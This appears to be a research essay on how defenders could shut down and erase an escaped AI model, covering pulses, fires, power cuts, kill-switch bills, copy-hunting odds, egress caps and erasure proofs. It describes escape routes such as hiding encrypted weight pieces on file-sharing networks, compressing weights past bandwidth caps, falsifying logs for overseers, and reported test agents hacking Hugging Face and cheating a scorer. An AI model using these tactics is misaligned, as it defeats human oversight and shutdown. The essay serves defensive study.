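Vermeer argues that HEMP would make sense only if four things were true. Exposed hardware would have to fail often enough, and no practical test short of a real burst could establish this. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them. The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back, although people would lose much of their own computing, communications and power. Finally, other nuclear states would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

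Real bursts provide little evidence about how much hardware would fail. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, and Soviet tests over Kazakhstan damaged long telephone and power lines. These tests predate modern microchips, which are more delicate but also much smaller and often better protected. Later laboratory tests by the Electric Power Research Institute, which Vermeer cites, found that shielding and surge protectors can reduce the damage even at high field strengths.

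The risk of retaliation is an even more serious problem. Warning other governments and convincing them of the attack's purpose might prevent a counterattack, but that would take time and cooperation, and the main attraction of HEMP was that one country could use it quickly and alone. Vermeer doubts that all four conditions could hold at once, especially for a worldwide attack. If defenders know which sites to target, he thinks they would probably do better to cut the power to a cluster of data centres or a region.

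### What a pulse does to stored data

Even if a pulse disabled every computer it reached, it would probably leave most stored weights intact. An electromagnetic wave with an electric field of 50,000 volts per metre has a magnetic field of

B = E/c = 50,000/(3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.7 × 10^-4 tesla,

or 1.7 gauss. That is only about three times the Earth's own field. The degausser that Wei and colleagues tried on flash chips, a device able to erase the hard disks of 2011, produced 14,000 gauss, more than 8,000 times as much. The pulse therefore can't reverse the magnetic grains on a disk or tape.

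Flash cells are also safe from the pulse's field. To move charge into or out of a cell, a chip applies a field of roughly a billion volts per metre across a thin insulating layer, and the pulse's peak field is about 20,000 times weaker. Surges that enter through the wiring are more dangerous, and could destroy the drive's controller or make it write bad data before it failed. But a surge that burns out the controller may still leave most of the memory cells with their charge, and a laboratory could then read the data directly from the chips.

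These are estimates from field strengths, and real drives might behave differently. A drive on a shelf is switched off and has no long cables attached, so it should be even safer than one in a server. Tape cartridges in a vault contain very little that a surge could damage. The pulse would clear working memory if it interrupted the power, as would an ordinary power cut.

The surge could make an encrypted drive's data unreadable by destroying the encryption key. Many drives keep this key in the controller or in a separate chip, and destroying the only copy has the same effect as deliberate cryptographic erasure. A defender could not rely on this, since the damage might stop the chip from working without erasing the key.

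A HEMP attack is therefore a very uncertain way to deny hardware to an AI. The defenders would still have to collect and destroy the drives afterwards, in a region without power or telephones.

### Two fires and a drone attack

In the early hours of 10 March 2021, a fire broke out at a site in Strasbourg run by the French cloud company OVHcloud. It destroyed a five-storey data centre and 4 of the 12 rooms in the building next door. The company switched off the rest of the site, and about 3.6 million websites went offline. According to a report by the local fire service, the site had no single external switch for the electricity, and it took about three hours to cut the supply.

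Many customers restored their services from copies elsewhere, but others lost everything. Facepunch Studios, the maker of the online game Rust, lost 25 servers and said it could not restore the data on them. Some customers had never paid for backups, and others had backups in the same place as the original data. In 2023 a commercial court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to compensate a firm whose backup had burned in the same building as its server.

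The fire in Daejeon, South Korea, on 26 September 2025 destroyed much more data from a smaller area. It started among lithium-ion batteries that workers were moving in a fifth-floor server room of the National Information Resources Service, which runs government computers. The fire took about 22 hours to put out and destroyed 96 government systems. Officials shut down several hundred others to protect them. Most of the systems had backups, but the government's online storage service, G-Drive, did not. It held 858 TB of civil servants' work files, all of which the government declared lost.

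Officials explained that G-Drive was too large and too slow to back up at another site. A 1 TB model, by contrast, would have filled little more than a thousandth of G-Drive, and a developer can copy it to another city in minutes over a fast link. A fire is most likely to permanently destroy large collections that nobody considers worth the cost of duplicating, unlike the weights of a valuable model, which are compact and expensive to replace.

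Both fires destroyed data by the weaker standards of permanence, in that the owners could not recover it with the methods and money they had. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory examination of the burned drives, so it is unclear how many stayed cool enough inside to keep their data, as the Columbia disk did. Someone trying to restore a dangerous model might pay for years of work with electron microscopes, which a government office wouldn't do to recover lost spreadsheets.

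Military strikes have also hit commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. It advised customers in the region to back up their data and move their work to other parts of the world.

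Amazon divides each region into zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that one local disaster should not affect every zone. Its main storage service can survive the complete loss of one zone. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, and many customer requests to read and write data failed. In its notices over the following days, Amazon gave no totals for destroyed servers or permanently lost data. Customers with a copy in another region could carry on from there, but those with everything in the Emirates had to wait to find out what Amazon could repair.

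The strikes are better evidence that an attack can interrupt service than that it can erase data. A few drones disrupted computing across a region, even though the buildings remained standing. Much of the disruption came from lost power and from water, neither of which removes magnetisation from a disk or charge from a flash cell. Such an attack might have stopped an AI from running in those buildings for days or weeks, but erasing it would have required a much more destructive attack on the storage in every zone, and any backup outside the region would still have survived.

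### Cutting off networks and power

Disconnecting a data centre does far less damage than bombing it, and the authorities can reconnect it if they were wrong. Vermeer considers extending disconnection to the whole internet. One method would be to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but this would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them outside the United States. Another would be to disable the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. But local copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

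Physically disconnecting the internet looks even less practical. More than 1,500 exchange points link its networks, and large companies also have private connections. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some routes would survive. Vermeer stresses that these measures could only contain a rogue AI, and people would then have to coordinate without the internet to eradicate it. His other option is specialised AI tools, which might delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. Such tools are still speculative, and their makers might lose control of them too.

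Cutting electricity to particular sites is more precise. The forum essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that a site using hundreds of megawatts cannot move, although models, staff and money can. Such a site depends on land, transformers, cooling and permits, all of which the authorities can see. The essay also suggests that control over energy may still work when software or chip-based controls fail.

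This argument is strong for training and for AI services with millions of users, but weak for a single hidden copy. One or two servers with eight accelerators each can run a 1 TB model, and each server uses about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight American homes. A utility would almost certainly notice a 100-megawatt site, which has enough power for about 10,000 such servers, but it might not notice one server in a small office.

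Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examined whether American authorities could cut off even a known site quickly. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. The paper sets out six responses to an AI that has escaped control, ordered from the most precise to the most disruptive:

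1. The developer or deployer detects the problem.
2. They disconnect the AI from networks and cancel its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities force network companies to disconnect it.
6. Authorities or utilities cut its grid power.

Cutting grid power matters only if every earlier measure fails. The developer might be unwilling to act, it might be unable to act, the AI might have turned the developer's own systems against the developer, or officials might not agree in time that the AI was out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures are not independent, because a capable AI could cause them deliberately by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. All four could therefore be more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. Four independent failures, each with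 a 10% chance, would occur together in only one in 10,000 emergencies.

Their example is a moderately dangerous AI in a known place. A mid-sized firm licenses a private copy of a frontier model, fine-tunes it for cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't intervene because the licence gives it no control over the fine-tuned agent or the hardware.

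If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order to the operator, which would take time. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, legal and institutional uncertainty, and backup power. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres, together using some 1,500 megawatts, to switch to their own power almost at once.

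Operators commonly keep enough diesel to run their generators for a day or more, so authorities who cut the grid supply would also have to stop the generators or prevent refuelling. Doing that on site requires the operator's cooperation or legal permission to enter, and officials with either could order the servers to be switched off. Cutting the grid supply from a distance therefore adds little unless the operator refuses to cooperate and the fuel is already low.

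The study's conclusion is convincing within its limits. It doesn't show that a power cut is physically impossible. It covers only American law and deliberately leaves out civilisation-threatening emergencies, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. It also assumes an AI that can't quickly move elsewhere, and warns that cutting the power is unlikely to work on one that can.

pv magazine's *Energy storage reshapes data center siting amid US regulatory pressure* (2025) describes a Texas law that allows utilities to disconnect large, non-critical industrial users, including data centres, during grid emergencies. Some operators have responded by planning sites with their own storage that depend less on the grid. The law was meant to keep homes supplied, and it can still do that if a disconnected data centre runs on its own power. But disconnection would not stop an AI running on that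 power.

### What the American kill-switch bills require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill applies only to companies that offer others an AI system whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

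These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
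- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, which includes the AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The order must be proportionate to the incident, so it might begin with a limit on use. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and officials could then inspect the results. The government would not get its own switch or direct access to the company's servers. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though that request would not suspend the order, and it could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which would equal a year's revenue in 25 days for a company with the minimum $500 million.

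The bill would deal with part of the legal delay that Colgan and colleagues describe, because the secretary could act before any court had ruled. But they also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The mid-sized firm in their example would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the developer, which might be covered, has no means of shutting down the firm's agent.

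The bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents within structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Lawyers could dispute whether an attack on an outside company still counts as part of a test.

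As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, since elected to the fourth-highest Democratic position in the House, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for AI safety rules in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

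*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the Republican senator was about to propose the bill in the Senate, but that no AI bill had a date for a vote. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on developing superintelligent AI. WLRN's account of these proposals mentions no duty to erase existing weights.

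The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and its operating records "as soon as practicable". Deleting the weights would break the same part of the law as ignoring the order, and would carry the same maximum fine of $20 million a day. The bill sets no date after which the company may delete them, and gives the secretary no explicit power to order their destruction.

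Keeping the weights at first would let investigators test the model to find out what went wrong and whether related models have the same fault. A wrongly accused company would also need the weights to prove its case. But a thief could steal the preserved weights, or later management could restart the model. The bill doesn't specify how many copies to keep or how to guard them. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring the company to keep one encrypted copy offline, destroy the others, and erase the key once the investigation ends.

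## Finding and destroying every copy

Destroying a data centre, or erasing the weights stored there, eliminates a model only if no other copy exists. Even a model that has never escaped can have hundreds of copies.

### Copies that arise without an escape

Suppose a developer trains a 1 TB model for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every day. The early checkpoints are poor, but those from the last few weeks may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The developer then runs the model on 100 groups of accelerators, each with one copy of the weights in memory and another on a nearby drive for quick restarts. That makes 290 copies, not counting compressed versions, fine-tuned versions and files that engineers have sent to testers. Backup software may also copy many of these files to another site every night and keep them for weeks after somebody deletes the originals.

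Cloud companies also duplicate their customers' files. Some store whole copies at several sites. Others use an error-correcting code to turn a file into n pieces, any k of which can restore it, and spread them over different drives or buildings. The customer usually can't see where the pieces are and has to trust the company's delete command.

For example, a 1 TB file might become 20 pieces, any 5 of which restore it. Each piece is 200 GB, so together they take up 4 TB, the same as four plain copies. Destroying 15 pieces achieves nothing, because the remaining five still restore the file exactly. Destroying a sixteenth makes exact recovery from the pieces alone impossible. If searchers have the same independent chance of destroying each item, the results are:

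| Chance of destroying each copy or piece | All four plain copies gone | Coded file beyond exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 41% | 63% |
| 70% | 24% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.6% |

Thorough searchers would find the coded file easier to destroy than the plain copies, but careless searchers would find it harder. Commercial systems usually store less spare data than the system in this example, so searchers would need to destroy a smaller share of the pieces.

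### The odds of destroying them all

If a model has N whole copies, and searchers find and destroy each one independently with probability p, the chance that they destroy all of them is

P = p^N.

If searchers have a probability p = 0.95 of destroying each of 20 copies, the probability P of destroying them all is only 0.36. On average one copy survives, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 20, the searchers need p = 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.997, which means missing no more than about one copy in 390.

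The chances of destroying different copies are rarely independent, and this can help the searchers. Suppose all 20 copies are in a single storage account, which the searchers have a 95% chance of finding and emptying. Each copy still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that all 20 are destroyed is 95%, instead of the 36% it would be if the chances were independent.

A copy that nobody knows about can defeat a search that is almost certain to destroy every known one. If searchers have an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each of 20 known copies, they have a 98% chance of destroying them all. But if there is also a 10% chance that a former employee saved the weights in an unlisted account, the overall chance of success falls to 88%, and more care with the known copies cannot raise it above 90%.

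Of all the things copies can share, an encryption key helps the defenders most. Suppose the 20 files all use one key, and the defenders have a 99% chance of destroying every copy of it. A readable model then survives only if the defenders fail both to find every file and to destroy every copy of the key. If those failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.64 × 0.01, or about 0.6%.

The formula also assumes that the searchers know how many copies there are. They could estimate the number with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search separately, without sharing their results, and then compare lists. If one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35/28 = 50. The teams have found 47 different copies, so about three are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for both teams to find,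 as deliberately hidden ones would be.

### What OpenAI found in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far of AI agents operating on other people's computers, and it led to a search for copies of a model. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents in its cybersecurity tests reached the public internet on 8 July through a flaw in a server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 production machines and took passwords, data and four private code repositories.

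OpenAI's narrative describes no copying of model weights, though it doesn't explicitly rule it out. The agents seem to have been trying to pass their tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents developed a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. The apparent lack of weight theft is therefore little evidence of what an AI trying to preserve itself would do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

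The agents did use several techniques that would help to hide a model. One agent encrypted a 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page on Hugging Face. For four days, agents kept passwords and attack code in another person's account on a storage platform. They also ran programs in a customer's container at a cloud company. But the amounts of data were small compared with a large model. One stolen file was 731 MB, less than a thousandth of 1 TB.

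Other agents later used some of what they left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found an encrypted signing key in the package server's files, along with the means to decrypt it, and used it to regain administrator access. Defenders who erase a model's weights but leave its notes and tools in place may help its successors.

OpenAI also had to track down the weights of the research model that drove most of the attack. By 23 July, its staff had reported shutting down all work with the model's family and locking down the weights. On 29 July, they found one more checkpoint in the family, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

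OpenAI missed a checkpoint for six days while searching its own systems, even though it had full access to its records and there was no sign that anyone was hiding checkpoints. This is good evidence that a first inventory can be incomplete. OpenAI kept the weights, so the case doesn't show whether it could have destroyed every copy.

### Copying is faster than responding

A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer a 1 TB file in

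8 × 10^12/10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes a little over two hours, and at 100 megabits per second it takes 22 hours. Each new copy can also become a source. If an AI had enough machines with fast links and free storage, and each finished copy immediately sent out another, the number of copies would double every 13 minutes. One copy would become 512 in two hours.

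OpenAI's response was much slower than that. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to their containment came eleven days later, on 19 July. In that time, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send out almost 1,200 copies of a 1 TB model. The agents relayed their traffic through other services and may have had a far slower connection, but even 100 megabits per second would have been enough for 11 copies.

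Human judgement also contributed to the delay. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

OpenAI has since set faster targets. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and to have them pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, a 10-gigabit link could carry 4.5 TB in that hour, enough for four complete copies. People are therefore too slow to stop a transfer over a fast link, so an automatic system has to slow it or cut it off.

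Gruetzemacher calls the period just after an escape the "self-exfiltration window". During this window, the AI is already operating independently but hasn't yet built up redundant copies, so it still depends on a few machines that investigators could identify. He expects it to be short. After that, defenders have to search for an unknown number of copies.

### Limiting what can leave

A limit on outgoing data keeps the number of places to search small. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no thief can have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. A limit can still leave room for research, because a model's useful output can be much smaller than its weights. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 GB, so a team could send out that much every day under a daily cap of 10 GB, while a 1 TB model would take 100 days to leave.

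Compression weakens this protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazeika, who found that a thief could probably compress a model to about 1 bit per weight, partly because retraining the compressed model could repair the damage. A trillion-weight model would then take up 125 GB, which a thief could copy out in 12.5 days under the same cap of 10 GB a day. OpenAI's agents had 11 days before the alert, so the cap would leave almost no margin against a similar delay.

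Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights and can block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes a stricter design that an AI company could use to resist the most capable state hackers. Machines with direct access to the weights would sit in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Hardware would cap the flow of data out of an enclave, so the limit would hold even if intruders secretly controlled the software. Anyone who needed to move more data would have to carry it on encrypted physical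 media. A company that followed these rules from the start of training would have only a short list of buildings and disks to search when it wanted to destroy the model.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that the design may make training across several sites infeasible. The design also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, which isn't true of a popular chatbot. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 TB of text, four times the size of a 1 TB model.

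One remedy is to compress the text, because language usually compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests placing a weaker model between the strongest one and its users. The strongest model would send only very short answers to the weaker model's questions, and the weaker model would write the full reply.

A cap on network traffic can help investigators establish that no complete copy of the model left over the network. They can rule this out if the total outflow since training began is well below the size of the smallest working version. The cap doesn't cover a drive that somebody carries out in a bag, or weights that left before the cap existed.

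### Known sites, escaped copies and published weights

The chance of destroying every copy depends mostly on who has had access to the weights. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres. Finding its stored copies is harder, as OpenAI's missed checkpoint shows, but searchers can at least question the owners and check records. A determined company might have a good chance of destroying every copy if it had encrypted the weights from the start and strictly limited outgoing data.

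Once someone has stolen the weights, the defenders no longer know where to look. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the spread if only a small group has the file, but that it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had copied it further. A thief can also keep the file offline, where network monitoring won't detect it.

An AI could make the search even harder by copying itself to outside computers. *Environments for killing AIs* suggested in 2013 that a hunted AI might upload an encrypted copy of itself to public file-sharing networks, perhaps hidden inside a pirated program that people would be reluctant to delete or admit to having. Finding the original upload wouldn't reveal who had downloaded it, and the AI wouldn't need to know, as long as small programs hidden on hacked computers had the keys to retrieve one copy. The essay adds that capturing one of those computers,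 and the keys on it, might not stop the others.

Large file sizes currently make it hard for a rogue AI to hide copies of itself on other people's computers. A 1 TB file is as big as 200 films of 5 GB each, and few people would store one without wondering what it was. The AI would have to compress itself heavily, or split the file among many hosts and rely on enough of them keeping their parts. Researchers run controlled tests of whether models can obtain computers and copy their own weights onto them, but defenders can't use these tests to work out how many copies exist after a real escape.

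Openly published weights are practically impossible to erase. The 2013 essay compares the task to removing a pirated film from the computer of everyone who had downloaded it. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, and governments have a 99.9% chance of destroying each copy. About ten copies would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about 1 in 22,000. Many of the copies would also be in countries that refused to take part. Once a dangerous model has been available for anyone to download, governments can realistically only try to control the hardware that runs it.

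### What a surviving file is worth without hardware

A missed copy of the weights matters less if suitable hardware is scarce, because the weights do nothing until a computer runs them. But Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model would fit on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. Governments would then have to extend their controls to small clusters, which he regards as much harder than restricting training.

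Many models could be run without accelerators, though slowly. To write one token, a computer has to read every weight the model uses for it. If a 1 TB mixture-of-experts model uses 3% of its weights for each token, the computer reads 30 GB per token. A good consumer flash drive supplies about 5 GB per second, so an ordinary PC could write one token every six seconds, or 14,400 a day, roughly the length of a long magazine article. A server with enough ordinary memory to hold the whole model might write several tokens per second.

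At those speeds, a surviving copy couldn't do the work of a data centre full of agents, and it would be poor at anything that required quick reactions. It could still email somebody for help or plan how to get better hardware. Denying accelerators to a rogue AI therefore makes a surviving file much less useful, but not useless.

Developers could also try to make a model that runs only on particular hardware, so a stolen file would be of little use elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues list this among their technical measures but rate its readiness as low, the grade they use for technologies without a working prototype.

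### Training the model again

Even if the defenders destroy every copy, the developer's staff still know how they made the model, and the training program and its settings fit on a memory stick. The training data is much bigger. A set of 20 trillion tokens is about 80 TB, 80 times the size of a 1 TB model, but much of it typically comes from public websites that anyone can collect again. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to protect their research, software and model outputs as well as their weights, since rivals could use these to build something comparable.

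The main obstacle to retraining is computing power, but the amount needed falls over time. Suppose a model took 100,000 GPUs to train. Training its equal on ten similar chips in the same number of months would require a 10,000-fold reduction in computing. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, that reduction would take about eight and a half years. At the fastest, a factor of 60 a year, it would take a little over two. Neither trend is certain to continue that long, and the gap between them shows how hard it is to predict how long destruction would keep a model out of reach.

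Governments could slow this progress by restricting research as well as chips. Barnett notes that relatively few people can currently advance the most capable models, so a secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. That obstacle would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

A retrained model might well behave like the original. When OpenAI investigated the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for breaking into systems it was not supposed to use. The break-ins became more common over the course of one training run. Retraining with the same tasks and rewards would probably teach similar habits, though a developer who knew the cause could change the tasks or rewards.

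Someone who wanted the original AI's particular goals or memories would probably need its logs or notes as well as its weights, so defenders who want to eliminate that AI have to look for all of these.

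## Proving that nothing has been kept

A defender who has destroyed every copy of a model may still be unable to convince anyone else of it. Inspectors can watch a drive melt, but they can only check for other copies by searching the places where one might be. A search that finds nothing makes a hidden copy less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a state has kept a copy, and that their search would find it half the time if one exists. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.1/0.9, or 11%. A second, independent search that is equally good would lower it to about 6%.

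A deletion program's own report is weak evidence that the data is gone. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014) point out in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* that existing programs return only "success" or "failure", which the user has to trust and can't easily check. They find this especially troubling when the program runs inside a security chip whose code the user can't see. A developer might well keep the key to encrypted weights in such a chip. In the 2011 tests by Wei and colleagues, one flash drive reported success even though all its data was intact.

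Barnett argues that if a state trained a catastrophically dangerous model and other states knew about it, it might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Tamper-proof logs might account for the copies that ordinary training creates, but somebody could still extract the weights by a side-channel attack, which infers data from physical effects such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. Barnett therefore calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He wants governments to monitor what the developer runs and watch for weights leaving, but warns that the weights may have left before the monitoring began.

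Parts of the problem do have solutions. The most rigorous one applies to a single device with a known amount of memory.

### Filling the memory with random numbers

A proof of secure erasure is a protocol by which a device convinces a verifier that it has overwritten its memory. The idea comes from a 2010 paper by Perito and Tsudik, *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, which deals with cheap sensors that may contain malware. The basic version has four steps:

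1. The verifier generates n random bits, where n is the size of the device's entire writable memory, and sends them to the device.
2. The device writes them to its memory, replacing everything that was there.
3. The device sends all n bits back.
4. The verifier compares them with its own copy.

Random data can't be compressed, so there is no room for anything else. If the device secretly keeps b bits of old data, it has only n − b bits of memory for the random string. Those can hold 2^(n − b) different values, whereas there are 2^n possible strings. The device can therefore return the right answer for at most a fraction

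2^(n − b)/2^n = 2^-b

of them. A device that kept just 100 bits would pass about once in 10^30 attempts, however much computing power it had.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a shorter reply. The device returns a message authentication code, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the data using a key. The key is the last part of the random data (at least 128 bits), so the device can't begin the calculation until the key arrives and must store everything sent before it. A hash, which is a fingerprint calculated without a key, would not be enough, because a cheating device could update it as the bits arrived and never store them. Unlike the basic version, this one depends on the strength of the code.

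On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and calculating the code took another 28 to 95 seconds. To save time, the device can calculate the code over a random sample of memory blocks. In the paper's example, malware occupies 51 of 5,120 blocks and the verifier checks 512. Perito and Tsudik put the chance of detection at 99.94%, but their own formula gives 99.4%, so the malware would escape about once in 170 attempts rather than once in 1,700. Proving that nothing remains requires checking the whole memory.

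### Short seeds and outside help

Sending a random string as large as the memory takes a long time over a slow link. Karvelas and Kiayias noted in *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2014) that the protocols known at the time required either sending that much data or doing computation that grew with the square of the memory size. A 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs was of the second kind. The verifier sends only a short random seed, and the device uses it to fill its memory with hashes called labels, each of which depends on several earlier labels. The verifier then asks for some of the labels.

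The counting argument fails here because anyone with the seed can recalculate every label, so the protection comes from timing. The designers choose the dependencies so that a device that has discarded labels must compute a long chain of hashes to restore one, which makes its answer late. Karvelas and Kiayias made the expansion much faster, but their method provably erases only 1/32 of the memory, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025).

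All these protocols fail if an accomplice elsewhere stores the data and supplies the answers. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with the verifier, and suggest jamming other radio signals. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming, which may also be illegal on some frequencies. He also sets out to prove that, under standard assumptions, no protocol can work unless the accomplice is at least a certain distance from the verifier.

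Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, use that distance. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and measures how long each answer takes. The accomplice can be as powerful as it likes and can help between questions, but it is too far away to answer one within the time limit. If the device is missing a share f of the blocks, its chance of answering r questions correctly is roughly

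(1 − f)^r.

With f = 10%, 71 questions reduce this to less than one in 1,000, which is why Gil-Pons and colleagues used that number in their tests. They tried seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the small computers inside household gadgets. The table gives the fastest results for five of the protocols on the quickest microcontroller.

| Protocol | What the verifier sends | Outside help | Share provably erased | Time for 8 KB |
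|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | full-size random data | assumed absent | all, by an informal proof | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | short seed | assumed absent | all | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | short seed | assumed absent | 1/32 | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | full-size random data | allowed from a distance | 90% | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, faster seed version | short seed | allowed from a distance | 90% | 7.2 s |

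No protocol was best in every test. On the two slower microcontrollers, which had a simpler Bluetooth link, Perito and Tsudik's method erased 2 KB in under three seconds, faster than most of the seed versions. The tests are good evidence about speed, but they do little to show that the protocols can clear a whole device, because the team erased only a fixed area of 2 to 8 KB. The program code has to stay in memory throughout, and one of the hash functions alone took more than 20 KB.

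### The protocol on one accelerator

Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so n is about 2.3 × 10^12 bits. A network link of 400 gigabits per second could deliver that much random data in 5.8 seconds. At 8 TB per second, the chip could then read it all back from memory in 0.04 seconds, though calculating the authentication code would take longer. The whole proof might take well under a minute. An accelerator has hundreds of thousands of times as much memory as the 2010 sensor, but its links are millions of times faster than the sensor's.

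A 90% guarantee would be too weak, because each accelerator could still hold up to 28.8 GB of old data. Together, 35 accelerators could hold a complete 1 TB model, and five could hold a version compressed to 125 GB. By the simple formula, about 6,900 questions would limit the old data to 0.1%, or 288 MB per accelerator, with the same one-in-1,000 risk of error. At ten microseconds each, the questions would take only 0.07 seconds.

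Timing is less useful inside a data centre than for a sensor on a desk. Light takes about 0.1 microseconds to travel through ten metres of fibre and back, which is less than an accelerator typically needs to fetch a number from its own memory. The verifier would therefore struggle to tell whether an answer came from the accelerator or from a machine in the next rack. It would have to unplug the other links or test every machine in the building at once, sending different random data to each so that none had room to store another's.

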